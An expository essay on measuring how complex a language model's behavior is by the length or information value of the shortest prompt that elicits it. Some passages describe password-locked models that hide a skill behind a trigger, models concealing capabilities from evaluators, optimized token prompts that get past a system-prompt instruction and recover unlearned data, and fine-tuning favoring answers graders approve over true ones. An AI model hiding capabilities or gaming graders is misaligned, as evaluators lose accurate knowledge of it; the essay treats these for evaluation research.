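# Prompt length as a measure of the complexity of a language model's behavior

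## Language models, prompts and description length

A language model is a program that takes text and computes probabilities for what comes next. Users can change how it responds, without changing the program, by adding something to the input: an instruction, a few worked examples, or a sequence of numbers that an optimizer has found. Some behaviors need only a word or two, others need pages, and some never appear however much the user adds. The smallest amount of added input that brings out a behavior can therefore measure how complex the behavior is for that model. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of its shortest description.

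A behavior here is a way of responding across a distribution of inputs, such as answering every question in French. A model shows the behavior when a score, such as the share of its answers that are in French, reaches a stated threshold. Eliciting a behavior means getting the model to show it by changing only the input.

### Tokens, embeddings and weights

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. In the notation of *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), the table is a matrix with one row for each of the V tokens and N columns, where N is typically much less than V. The embeddings pass through a deep neural network, the transformer, whose output is a probability for every token in the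 vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A network's weights are the numbers inside it, including the embedding table. Pretraining starts with random weights and adjusts them to minimize the average of −log p(x) over a vast collection of documents. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the procedure in full. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of that data at 32 terabytes.

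Post-training follows, on a dataset that is often orders of magnitude smaller and usually narrower in topic, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). Post-training of the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) consisted of supervised fine-tuning (more next-token training, on examples of good answers), preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own answers). Fine-tuning in the broad sense means any such further change to a pretrained model's weights. A frozen model is one whose weights no longer change, so any difference in its behavior must come from the input.

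### Text prompts, demonstrations and soft prompts

A text prompt, or hard prompt, consists of ordinary vocabulary tokens placed before the input. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) describes a typical text prompt as a task description, several examples, or both. The examples, called demonstrations, are worked cases of the behavior, such as five English sentences each followed by its French translation. When a model picks up the task from demonstrations without any change to its weights, this is called in-context learning. Demonstrations are also text, but they are measured by the number of examples rather than tokens.

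A soft prompt is made of vectors that don't have to match tokens in the vocabulary. Lester's team placed p new vectors in front of a model's embedded input and trained only those vectors. At each step, they computed how the loss on a training example would change with each number in the vectors, then adjusted the numbers slightly to lower it. For the largest model they used, a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion weights, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers.

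The embeddings of a text prompt's tokens form a soft prompt of the same length. In principle, then, the best soft prompt of a given length does at least as well as the best text prompt of that length, and it may do far better, since its vectors can take values that no token's embedding has. Soft prompts are also easier to search for, because gradient descent needs quantities that vary smoothly, and the choice of tokens is discrete.

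### Kolmogorov complexity

Write down the digit 1 ten thousand times. The result fills several pages, yet "print 1 ten thousand times" describes it completely. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, use this string to introduce Kolmogorov complexity, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. With U for a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program) and ℓ(p) for the length of program p,

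K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Regular strings have low complexity, but most strings do not, because there are too few short programs to describe them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. For example, a list of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list itself.

The conditional form supplies the computer with a second string y free of charge. Hutter (2007), in his own *Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines it as

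K(x | y) = min { ℓ(p) : U(y, p) = x }

If x is the list of coin tosses and y is the same list backwards, K(x) is about ten thousand bits and K(x | y) is the length of a program that reverses its input. Extra information can lower the complexity almost to zero, and never raises it by more than a constant. Conditional complexity is the quantity that matters for language models because a pretrained model already contains a lot of information about language and the world, which a description written for it can leave out.

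The value of K for any single string depends on the programming language. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points to the extreme case of a language with a built-in command for the object being described, which makes the object's complexity trivially small. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal languages, there is a constant C such that the two complexities of any string differ by at most C. The proof puts a compiler, written in LISP, that translates Java into LISP in front of the shortest Java program for x. The result is a LISP program for x that is longer than the Java program only by the length of the compiler, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction. The constant may be large, however, and Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that the theory makes meaningful statements about how complexity grows with longer strings,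 but that saying one particular string has complexity b means little.

How far the invariance theorem carries over to prompts depends on the role of the model. Vergara-Browne's team treats the weights as the free string y, lets an ordinary computer run programs that use them, and proves that the resulting measure, task complexity, is invariant up to a constant. *Prompting Complexity* (Cosma, 2026) instead treats the model itself as the computer and the shortest plausible text prompt as the program. In that case no invariance theorem holds across models, because the proof requires a compiler. Here the compiler would be a prompt that makes one model imitate another, and nothing guarantees that such a prompt exists.

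### Why only upper bounds are available

No program computes K for every string. Suppose a 100,000-bit program did. A second program could use it to compute K for each string in order of length and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program would be only slightly longer than the first, so it would describe in little more than 100,000 bits a string that has no description under a million, which is a contradiction. (If the first program is longer, a number larger than a million gives the same contradiction.) Trying all programs from the shortest upwards does not work either, because some run forever and no general method can tell which.

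The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), so a file compressor such as gzip gives an easy upper bound for any file. A longer search may find a shorter program, but there is no general way to know whether the shortest one found so far is close to the minimum.

For a real model, by contrast, one could in principle find the shortest prompt for certain by trying every prompt that fits in the context, the finite stretch of text the model can take in at once. But with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens, which is too many to try. In practice, the length of a reported shortest prompt for a large model is also an upper bound, and failing to find any prompt is weak evidence that none exists.

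### Surprisal as a code length

A language model also gives a description length for a text without a search over programs. This length is the text's surprisal, −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model assigns to the text x. A text with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has ten. Surprisal is the right measure because, by Shannon's source coding theorem, no code can use fewer bits on average than the average surprisal under the true distribution.

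Arithmetic coding produces a code that exceeds a text's surprisal by at most 2 bits, a bound that *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) states for whole texts, not for each token. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, work through the four-letter text AIXI. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. The letter A has probability 0.45 and gets the part from 0 to 0.45. The coder then divides that part using the probabilities of each letter after A, and the letter I gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the width of the interval equals the probability of the whole text, and the coder writes just enough binary digits to identify that interval, here 0101010. A less probable text leaves a narrower interval, which takes more digits to identify.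 A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the letters.

The decoder must have the model, so this is a conditional description. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that, up to a constant, the surprisal of a text after a given context is an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity given that context, for a reference machine that has the model and the coder built in. In the experiments by Delétang's group, Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but adding the weights to the compressed file brought the total to 1,408.9%. Current models also do well on text too recent for their training data. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) found that Google's Gemma-4-31B compressed news to 7.46% of its original size and Python code to 4.15%, again excluding the weights.

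Surprisal measures how improbable one exact text is under a language model, but many different texts can exhibit the same behavior. For example, a thousand different French answers to a question would all count as answering in French. A measure for behaviors has to allow for this variation.

### The general form

Let M be a frozen model, D a distribution over inputs x, and S a function that scores a response to x. Write M(u, x) for the response when the model receives an added input u along with x. The complexity of the behavior at threshold τ, relative to M, is

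C(τ | M) = min { size(u) : E[S(x, M(u, x))] ≥ τ }

where E is the average over inputs drawn from D. For the French example, D might be a collection of English questions, S might be 1 for an answer in French and 0 otherwise, and τ might be 0.95. The prompt "Answer in French" probably suffices for any current chat model, so the complexity is at most a few tokens. A behavior that the model already shows by default has complexity zero. If no u reaches the threshold, the complexity is infinite. Raising τ can only raise the complexity or leave it where it was, because an input that meets the higher standard also meets the lower one.

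The formula leaves several choices open, beginning with the unit of size. One can count tokens, demonstrations, vectors or bits, but these units are not interchangeable. Naming one token out of 128,000 takes at most 17 bits, while a single soft-prompt vector may hold thousands of numbers. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, objects to token counts because a short hint can be decisive and a long prompt irrelevant. Taking the minimum removes irrelevant length, but short, decisive hints remain a problem because a rare technical term and "the" each still count as one token.

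The set of allowed inputs matters as much. Cosma allows only plausible human-readable text, which keeps the search close to what people would write. A wider set that includes arbitrary token strings or free vectors can lower the minimum length but not raise it, and the shortest input may then be one that no user would type.

The level of performance that counts as showing a behavior, such as 80% or 90% accuracy, is often arbitrary. Vergara-Browne's group saw no principled way to choose a threshold, so they plotted size against performance instead. Another option is to add input until more of it stops helping and report that point.

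Finally, the formula does not count the effort of searching for a prompt. People try prompts by hand, programs try them automatically, and gradient descent finds soft prompts, but each method can miss the best input. In *Why is prompting hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) studied small predictors of binary sequences and found that the best conditioning sequence can be unintuitive. It was easier to understand given the pretraining distribution, which users of a real model usually cannot see. A behavior can therefore look complex because nobody thought of the right prompt.

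### Why alignment researchers want such a measure

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. This is difficult partly because training data are usually consistent with more than one behavior. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on questions whose answers human graders can check. The model could earn full marks by giving true answers or by giving whatever answers the graders will approve. These behaviors differ only on questions that graders get wrong. Many researchers think that training, like Occam's razor, favors the simpler of the solutions that fit. If they are right, predicting which behavior the model will learn requires knowing which is simpler.

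For a pretrained model, the relevant measure of simplicity is how short a behavior's description can be given what the model has already learned. A program that defined "what a grader would approve" from nothing would be very long, but a model pretrained on terabytes of human writing may need only those few words. Prompt length is an easy way to estimate this relative simplicity. Experiments would have to test whether it also predicts what fine-tuning selects, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, unlike prompting.

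The measure has a more immediate use in testing models for dangerous capabilities. Eliciting a capability shows that it exists, but Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, points out that failing to elicit it shows much less, since another prompt might have worked and a strong enough model might conceal what it can do. Nordby prefers to measure how hard a behavior is to reach by counting the trained vectors needed to elicit it. A behavior that takes one vector is trivially accessible, one that takes many is remote, and one that no number of vectors can elicit may be impossible to reach through the input. Training the vectors requires access to the model's weights, so the method suits developers, and evaluators they give access to, better than attackers who can only type prompts.

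## The length of the shortest text prompt

Most people who use a language model can only type, so the measure that fits their situation counts ordinary text. Cosma defines the prompting complexity of a text as the length of the shortest plausible prompt that makes a fixed model produce exactly that text. The model is instruction-tuned, meaning that its developers have trained it to follow requests. With f for the model, t for the target text and |p| for the length of a prompt p,

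Ψ(t | f) = min { |p| : p is plausible and f(p) = t }

Writing f(p) as a single text assumes deterministic decoding, in which a fixed rule picks each token. The most common such rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable next token. If the tokens were sampled randomly instead, the same prompt could produce the target on one run and a different text on the next.

Cosma illustrates the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who email each other using the same model. Each writes a few rough notes and has the model expand them into a long, polished message. Relative to the model they share, the long messages contain little information beyond the notes. Prompting complexity is the length of the shortest notes from which the model could produce a given message.

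### Exact texts, approximate texts and specifications

Few users need one exact wording. Cosma therefore adds a version for approximate outputs, which accepts any output within a distance ε of the target under some chosen measure of distance. Cosma calls it "soft prompting complexity", but it has nothing to do with soft prompts, the learned vectors described above. A further version, behavioral prompting complexity, accepts any output that meets a specification. With B for the set of outputs that meet it,

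Ψ(B | f) = min { |p| : p is plausible and f(p) is in B }

This last version includes the other two as special cases. It gives the exact measure when B contains a single text, and the approximate measure when B contains every text within ε of the target. Enlarging B cannot raise the minimum, so the shortest prompt for a specification is never longer than the shortest prompt for any single text that meets it. A prompt for a particular email declining an invitation may need to include most of the email's words, while "politely decline this invitation" is enough to get an acceptable one.

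The set B describes one output, but a behavior such as answering in French has to hold across many inputs. A single prompt that works for all of them must be at least as long as the shortest prompt that works for the hardest input.

Because Cosma allows only plausible, human-readable prompts, the result also depends on which prompts count as plausible. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) avoids this choice by measuring each prompt by how improbable it is under a language model. Gibberish is then allowed, but it counts as longer than a natural sentence with the same number of tokens.

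### Enumeration and the missing invariance theorem

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, prompting complexity is computable. Only finitely many prompts fit in the context, so a computer can try them in order of length, and each run ends by the time the context is full.

The time this procedure takes grows exponentially with prompt length, and Pass observes that no faster way to compute the measure is known. At a thousand prompts a second, a computer using the 128,256-token vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models would need about two minutes to test all the one-token prompts, about six months for all the two-token prompts and some 67,000 years for all the three-token prompts.

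Cosma accepts that, without an invariance theorem, one model may produce a text from a short prompt while another needs a long prompt or cannot produce the text at all. For example, if a song appeared many times in one model's training data but came out after a second model's training ended, the first model may need only the title, while the second needs nearly the full lyrics. A prompt that made the second model imitate the first would have to convey what the first had learned and still fit in the context. Texts also cannot grow without limit, so we cannot assume that they will eventually be long enough to make the length of such a prompt negligible.

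Cosma counts the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the chat template wrapped around the user's words and the decoding rule as parts of the interpreter, along with the model's weights. Changing any of these can change the length of the shortest prompt.

### What counting rules out

Short prompts can produce only a limited number of texts, however capable the model is. At about 17 bits per token, a ten-token prompt carries at most about 170 bits, so there are about 2¹⁷⁰ such prompts. Under deterministic decoding, each produces one text, so together they can produce at most about 2¹⁷⁰ texts.

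For a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of prompts shorter than n tokens is

1 + V + V² + … + Vⁿ⁻¹ = (Vⁿ − 1) / (V − 1)

There are Vⁿ texts of exactly n tokens, so the share that have a prompt at least one token shorter than the text is below 1/(V − 1), or about one in 128,000. This limit falls by a factor of about 128,000 for each additional token by which the prompt must be shorter.

Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, and texts that people write are much more predictable. Tan, Li and Shen compressed news to 7.46% of its original size, which is about 0.6 bits per character, or roughly 3 bits per token. If that is close to the true information content, a typical news article of 1,000 tokens carries about 3,000 bits and needs a prompt of at least 3,000/17, or nearly 180 tokens. A shorter prompt may produce an article about the same event, but it will rarely produce that exact article.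 If plausible prompts are as predictable as news, they also carry only about 3 bits per token, so the shortest plausible prompt for a typical article is about as long as the article.

The same argument applies to behaviors that contain arbitrary detail. Suppose a model has to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions according to an answer key made by tossing a coin. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible keys, so most require a prompt of at least 59 tokens. This bound doesn't apply to answering in French, because very many different sets of answers would satisfy that requirement.

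A counting argument gives a minimum prompt length for most texts, but a prompt of that length may not exist, because many prompts lead to the same output and some outputs may have no prompt at all. A text with a short program may also lack a short prompt. A few lines of code can print a thousand digits of π starting from the trillionth, but a model that has to compute them within its context will probably fail. A short prompt does, however, guarantee a short description of the text given the model. A prompt of k tokens takes about 17 × k bits, so the text's Kolmogorov complexity conditional on the model is at most about that many bits plus a constant.

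### Texts with a prompt shorter than themselves

The exceptions to the counting argument are texts with a regular pattern, such as the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and texts that the model has memorized. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) use the second exception to test for memorization. Their adversarial compression ratio divides the number of tokens in a text by the number of tokens in the shortest prompt that reproduces it exactly under greedy decoding. They call a text from the training data memorized if the ratio is above 1. They designed the test for disputes over copyright and data use, where a count of tokens is easier to explain to a court than a probability. Patterned texts such as the number sequence also score very high, and they left these aside as a gray area.

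Unlike Cosma, Schwarzschild's team allowed any string of tokens as a prompt. An automatic search began with five random tokens and repeatedly swapped tokens to make the model more likely to produce the target text. After a success it tried again with one token fewer, and after a failure with five more. The main tests used Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with public training data. The search found a prompt shorter than the text for 47% of 100 famous quotations, and the average ratio of text length to prompt length was 1.17. For ChatGPT's paraphrases of the quotations, the share fell to 11% and the average ratio to 0.68. With larger Pythia models, the search found a prompt shorter than the text for more of the original quotations.

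The search found no prompt shorter than the text itself for any of 100 strings of random tokens, or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the model's training. The result for random strings adds little, because a counting argument already predicts it. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the chance that any of 100 random strings has a shorter prompt is about 1 in 500. The news sentences are a better test, because ordinary English is predictable enough that shorter prompts could exist.

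All these ratios depend on the search method, and a better one might find shorter prompts, which would raise the ratios. When the team repeated the experiment with a search that did not use gradients, the prompts were slightly longer, but the four kinds of text compared in much the same way.

Short optimized prompts also revealed knowledge that ordinary questions did not. Schwarzschild's team used the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to tell Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotes. The model then refused, even with two added tokens that had earlier produced a particular quotation, but a new search found other tokens, nearly as few, that produced it again. The team also fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of this unlearning, the model could no longer complete any of those answers exactly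 from the ordinary questions, but prompts shorter than the answers could still produce a considerable share of them. *Obliviate*, a paper on a different unlearning method, later used the ratio to test what a model retained of the first five sentences of Harry Potter.

A ratio above 1 is weaker evidence of memorization than these results suggest. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the published code on two versions of Llama 2 13B, with eight target texts each. In 11 of the 16 runs, the code marked a prompt as successful even though the model did not reproduce the target when it generated text freely. Cooper's team has no record of the original runs, so it does not claim that the error affected the published numbers.

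The team then tried a looser criterion, which required the target's tokens to have an average probability (a geometric mean) of at least 0.9. A 14-token prompt met it for a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". A 22-token prompt met it for a 23-token sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson spoke during the 2026 NBA Finals. Llama 2 cannot have memorized Brunson's sentence, since the model's training ended years earlier. However, the looser criterion makes this counterexample less decisive, because at an average of 0.9 per token, the whole sentence may have a probability of only about 9%, and greedy decoding might not produce it.

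The prompt for Brunson's sentence also contained several of the sentence's words. This is a defect in a test of memorization, and Cooper's team suggests penalizing words shared between prompt and target. They also argue that any claim of memorization needs a comparison with similar texts from outside the training data. Copied words are not a problem when the ratio is used to measure conditional complexity, because the prompt has to supply whatever the model lacks, and sometimes the shortest way to supply a word is to write it out.

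### How far ten tokens reach

Long texts are hard to elicit partly because every token has to be right. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied a much easier target, a single next token. They borrowed the reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems. The reachable set for a passage contains every output that some prompt of at most k tokens can produce when placed before the passage. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset of passages and targets if the target lies outside the reachable set in at most a fraction ε of cases.

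The experiments used three models from 2023, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, and passages from Wikipedia articles. The search tried prompts of increasing length, from one token to ten, and a prompt succeeded if it made the target the model's most probable next token. In the first experiment, the targets were the words that came next in 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens. Prompts of ten tokens or fewer succeeded more than 97% of the time for every model. In the second, the targets were the model's 75 most probable next tokens after each of 25 passages, and the success rate was at least 85%.

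Results were much worse for targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking of tokens by likelihood. Prompts of up to ten tokens made the target Falcon-7b's most likely output in only 46.43% of cases. In those cases, the required prompt length hardly depended on how unlikely the target initially was, and four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A low initial probability is therefore a poor guide to the required prompt length, at least for single tokens.

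Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so each token can carry 16 bits and there are as many one-token prompts as possible targets. By counting alone, one-token prompts could reach every target. Yet ten-token prompts, which can carry 160 bits, reached fewer than half of the randomly chosen targets. Either the remaining targets have no ten-token prompt or the search missed it, and the experiment does not show which. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, notes that the prompts found by a search give only a lower bound on the reachable set, and that an upper bound has to come from theory.

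Bhargava's team proved one such upper bound, for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. The layer's output is a sum of contributions from the fixed passage and from the prompt. To produce a desired output, the prompt's contribution has to cancel whatever part of the passage's contribution points in another direction. Let r be the size of that unwanted part at some position, when the layer receives the passage alone. The desired output is unreachable with k prompt tokens if

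r > k · γ

where γ depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the largest size allowed for the embeddings. The right-hand side grows in proportion to k, so a longer prompt leaves fewer outputs that the theorem can rule out. A full model has dozens of layers with other operations between them, and the theorem does not extend to it. It cannot show which of Falcon's missing targets were truly out of reach.

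Control theorists call a system controllable if it can reach every target from every starting point, which is a stronger condition than reaching one target from one passage. *GenCtrl* (2026) derives statistical bounds for estimating both from samples. Applied to current language models and image generators, these bounds indicate that the models are seldom controllable, even on simple tasks. High success rates like those for the 5,000 Wikipedia passages are therefore weak evidence of how reliably a prompt could impose a behavior across all inputs.

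### When the best prompt looks wrong

No one can search all prompts for a large model, so Wenliang and colleagues studied a setting small enough to search completely. Their models predicted sequences of zeros and ones, which can be thought of as coin tosses. Prompts were limited to 15 binary tokens, so a computer could test every one. The team found more than 250,000 optimal prompts for over a thousand predictors. Some of the predictors were ideal Bayesian predictors, which weigh each hypothesis exactly as probability theory prescribes, and others were neural networks trained to approximate them.

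In the simplest case, each training sequence came from one of two coins, chosen with equal probability. The first coin gave ones 20% of the time and the second 70%. The task was to make the predictor behave as if the sequence came from the second coin. The best prompt is all ones, rather than the more obvious choice of a typical sample from that coin, which is about 70% ones. By Bayes' rule, each 1 in the prompt multiplies the odds in favor of the second coin by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each 0 multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Five ones raise the odds from even to about 525 to 1. A typical sample of ten tosses, with seven ones and three zeros, is twice as long but raises them only to about 339 to 1. A prompt of all ones doesn't resemble the task, and it makes sense only to someone who knows that the alternative was a 20% coin.

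The length of the best prompt can also jump. Suppose the task is to imitate a coin that gives ones 60% of the time, which never appeared in training. The predictor has to mix its two hypotheses, and only certain mixtures are available. If it has to predict just one toss, one can work out the best prompts by hand from the same odds:

| Limit on prompt length | Best prompt | Predicted chance of a one |
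|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | a single 1 | 58.9% |
| 3 to 9 | two ones and a zero | 61.1% |
| 10 | five ones and five zeros | 59.8% |

The complexity of this task is one token if the prediction must be within two percentage points of 60%, and ten tokens if it must be within one point. Half the tokens in the ten-token prompt are zeros, although the target coin mostly gives ones. Someone who tested prompts of up to nine tokens would see no improvement beyond three tokens and might conclude that short prompts are best. Wenliang's team suspects that some earlier reports that short prompts are best for real language models came from searching too little among longer prompts.

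A searcher has to judge prompts on a finite sample of the task, and different prompts may score best on different samples. For the two-coin predictors, the team often failed to find the true optimum this way, and a larger sample did not always help. Many prompts perform almost equally well, so which one scores highest on a sample is a matter of chance. Missing the optimum matters more for interpreting a prompt than for using it, since a near-optimal prompt does nearly as well. It matters less for a length defined by a threshold, provided the threshold is not too close to the best achievable score.

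A more realistic experiment had predictors choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. Their training data came from players of varying skill, and the task was to find prompts that made them play like an expert. The predictors earned more with the best prompts than with demonstrations by the expert, and the best prompts needed only a quarter of the length to produce the same return. Oddly, those prompts showed a player who mostly kept to the better machine and explored little. Even when each prompt was evaluated on 100,000 simulated games, the search identified a best one only about 80% of the time.

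The team also tested GPT-2 and Gemma-3 on film reviews, choosing among prompts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 250 reviews, the team rarely identified the best prompt in the pool, and it needed about 1,700 to identify it half the time. The best prompts tended to be very short, and their tone did not always match that of the reviews they were supposed to predict. An exhaustive search was impossible, so these prompts were the best only within the pool. The exact results hold for the binary predictors, which the team describes as drastic simplifications of language.

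### A short prompt that a search may never find

A behavior can have a short prompt that is almost impossible to discover. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show a skill only when given a password. The training set included each problem twice, with a weak answer when the password was absent and a strong answer when the password came before and after the problem. The default password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" To stop other added text from unlocking the skill, 80% of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as "Password: 1234".

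If the training works, about twenty tokens are enough to bring out the full skill, so the skill's prompting complexity is low. But an evaluator who does not know the password sees a weak model and may well conclude that the skill is absent. Automatic search is also difficult, because methods that improve a prompt step by step need some near misses to score better than others, and training on wrong passwords probably removes many of those differences.

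Two prompts with the same number of tokens can differ greatly in how hard they are to guess. Suppose one model's password is a natural sentence of ten tokens with a surprisal of 40 bits, and another's is a string of ten random tokens. Someone who draws candidate sentences from a language model will hit the first after about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, attempts on average. Even drawing uniformly over all tokens takes about 2¹⁷⁰ attempts to hit the second. *Artificiality's First Exam* scores prompts by probability instead of length because a search can follow the model's own probabilities and so find probable prompts sooner.

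Checking a prompt takes little compute, since it only requires running the prompt on the test inputs and seeing whether the score reaches the threshold. Finding a prompt that works can take considerable time, even for single sentences and small models. Schwarzschild's team needed a few minutes on one graphics card for highly compressible texts and about ten hours in the worst cases. A reported prompt length is therefore more informative when it comes with the search method and the time spent.

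Researchers can use password-locked models to test how informative a failed prompt search is. Having planted the password, they know that a short prompt unlocks the skill, so they can give the model to a searcher who doesn't know this and record how often the search succeeds. If the search regularly misses planted passwords of twenty tokens, its failure on an ordinary model is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill.

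## Counting bits of information instead of tokens

Pass objects to counting tokens because a token count measures how much text a user supplied, not how much the text helped. A model stuck on a proof may need only the words "try induction", while ten pages on the history of the theorem may not help it at all. Pass instead measures, in bits, how much easier a prompt makes it for the model to produce one particular output.

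Algorithmic information theory defines the information that p provides about z as K(z) − K(z | p), the number of bits that p saves in describing z. Pass sees two obstacles to using this formula: no program can compute K, and K doesn't account for the time a computation takes. Pass gets around the first by replacing the universal computer with the language model.

### Sampling randomness as the program

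In Cosma's definition, the prompt is the program and the model is the computer. Pass treats the prompt as part of the computer, and the random numbers used to sample tokens as the program. A single random number between 0 and 1, with unlimited binary digits, is enough to sample a whole output. As in arithmetic coding, the sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities, picks the token whose part contains the number, and then divides that part in the same way for the next token. Each output z therefore has its own interval, whose width is P(z | p), the probability that the model, given the prompt p, produces z and then stops.

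A program specifies the first binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. It forces the output z if every number that begins with those digits lies in z's interval, and the complexity of z given p is the length of the shortest program that forces it. Suppose z's interval runs from 0.35 to 0.55, so its probability is 0.2. The program 011 forces z because the numbers that begin with those digits run from 0.375 to 0.5. No two-digit program can force z, because two digits leave a range of width 0.25, which is wider than z's interval. The complexity is therefore 3 bits, while the surprisal, −log₂ 0.2, is about 2.3 bits.

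Pass proves that the complexity is never below the surprisal and always less than two bits above it. The lower bound holds because m digits leave a range of width 2⁻ᵐ, which must fit into an interval of width P(z | p). For the upper bound, let w be the interval's width and s the largest power of ½ no greater than w/2, so that s is more than w/4. The first multiple of s inside the interval is less than s from the left end, so the range from that multiple to the next also fits. Specifying this range takes −log₂ s digits, which is less than −log₂ w + 2.

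For an output with hundreds of bits of surprisal, two bits hardly matter, so Pass works with the surprisal itself.

### The value of a prompt

With P(z) for the probability of z when the user adds nothing, the value of a prompt p for an output z is the surprisal that it removes:

Value(p; z) = log₂ [ P(z | p) / P(z) ]

A value of b bits means that the prompt makes the output 2ᵇ times as likely. Any fixed background, such as the developer's standing instructions, counts as part of the model. In the following example, with invented probabilities, z is the answer to a riddle:

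| Added prompt | Tokens | Probability of z | Surprisal of z | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| a good hint | 4 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 8 bits |
| a page of irrelevant text | 500 | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| a misleading hint | 4 | 1/16,384 | 14 bits | −4 bits |

No prompt can be worth more than 10 bits here, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but a prompt that makes the behavior less likely can reduce its log probability by any number of bits.

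Negative values have no close counterpart in the classical theory, where a program can ignore a useless input with only a small constant increase in length. A language model may be unable to ignore text in its prompt. In the classical theory, a short string also can't be worth much more than its own length, because a program for z could include the string. A sampling program only selects among the outputs and cannot add text to the prompt, so a one-token trigger can be worth hundreds of bits if it makes a long output likely. Pass compares such a trigger to a short key that unlocks a long encrypted message.

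In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024), Xie, Qi and colleagues had already divided the same quantity by the output's total surprisal to get the share of an AI-assisted text's information that comes from the human. On samples of real chatbot use, the score was 92.86% for one request to edit a text and 16.14% for one request for creative writing. The team also asked three annotators which text in each of 1,500 pairs showed more human contribution, and the majority verdict matched the score for 95.93% of the pairs. Agreement would probably have been lower on random pairs, because the team used only pairs whose scores differed by more than ten percentage points.

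Xie and colleagues extended the score to texts whose prompt is unknown. They assume that under any plausible prompt the tokens of the text would have an average probability (a geometric mean) of at least some level τ. A prompt for a text z of N tokens must then have a value of at least

−log₂ P(z) − N · log₂(1/τ)

This is a lower bound that needs no search, whereas a prompt search gives only upper bounds on length. However, it bounds value rather than length, so a short trigger could still meet it.

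### Charging for thinking

Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, which complicates the formula in two ways. The reasoning is sampled randomly, so the probability of a given answer varies from run to run. A good hint may also help mainly by shortening the reasoning, which comparing final probabilities would not measure.

Pass takes the remedy from Leonid Levin, who in 1973 defined a complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. For a thinking model, let H be one sampled stretch of thinking, and let κ(t) be the cost of an attempt that uses t tokens of it. The complexity of z along H is

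min over t of { −log₂ P(z | p, first t tokens of H) + log₂ κ(t) }

One stops the thinking at every possible point, makes the model answer each time, and keeps the point with the lowest total. Pass then takes the median over many samples of H. The value of the prompt is the median without the prompt minus the median with it.

Suppose someone keeps the first t tokens of thinking fixed and samples answers until z appears. If z has probability P at that point, this takes 1/P attempts on average, so the expected work is κ(t)/P. The sum in braces is the logarithm of this quantity, so a prompt with a value of b bits divides the typical work of reproducing z by 2ᵇ.

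In another invented case, the answer is 10 tokens long, and we measure the expected number of tokens the model generates to get a correct answer. Without a hint, an immediate answer is right once in 4,096 attempts, so the expected total is 40,960 tokens. If the model first thinks for 990 tokens, it is right half the time, and the expected total falls to 2,000. With a hint, it reaches the same success rate after only 115 tokens of thinking, for an expected total of 250. If these runs are typical, the hint is worth log₂(2,000/250) = 3 bits, even though it doesn't raise the final success rate.

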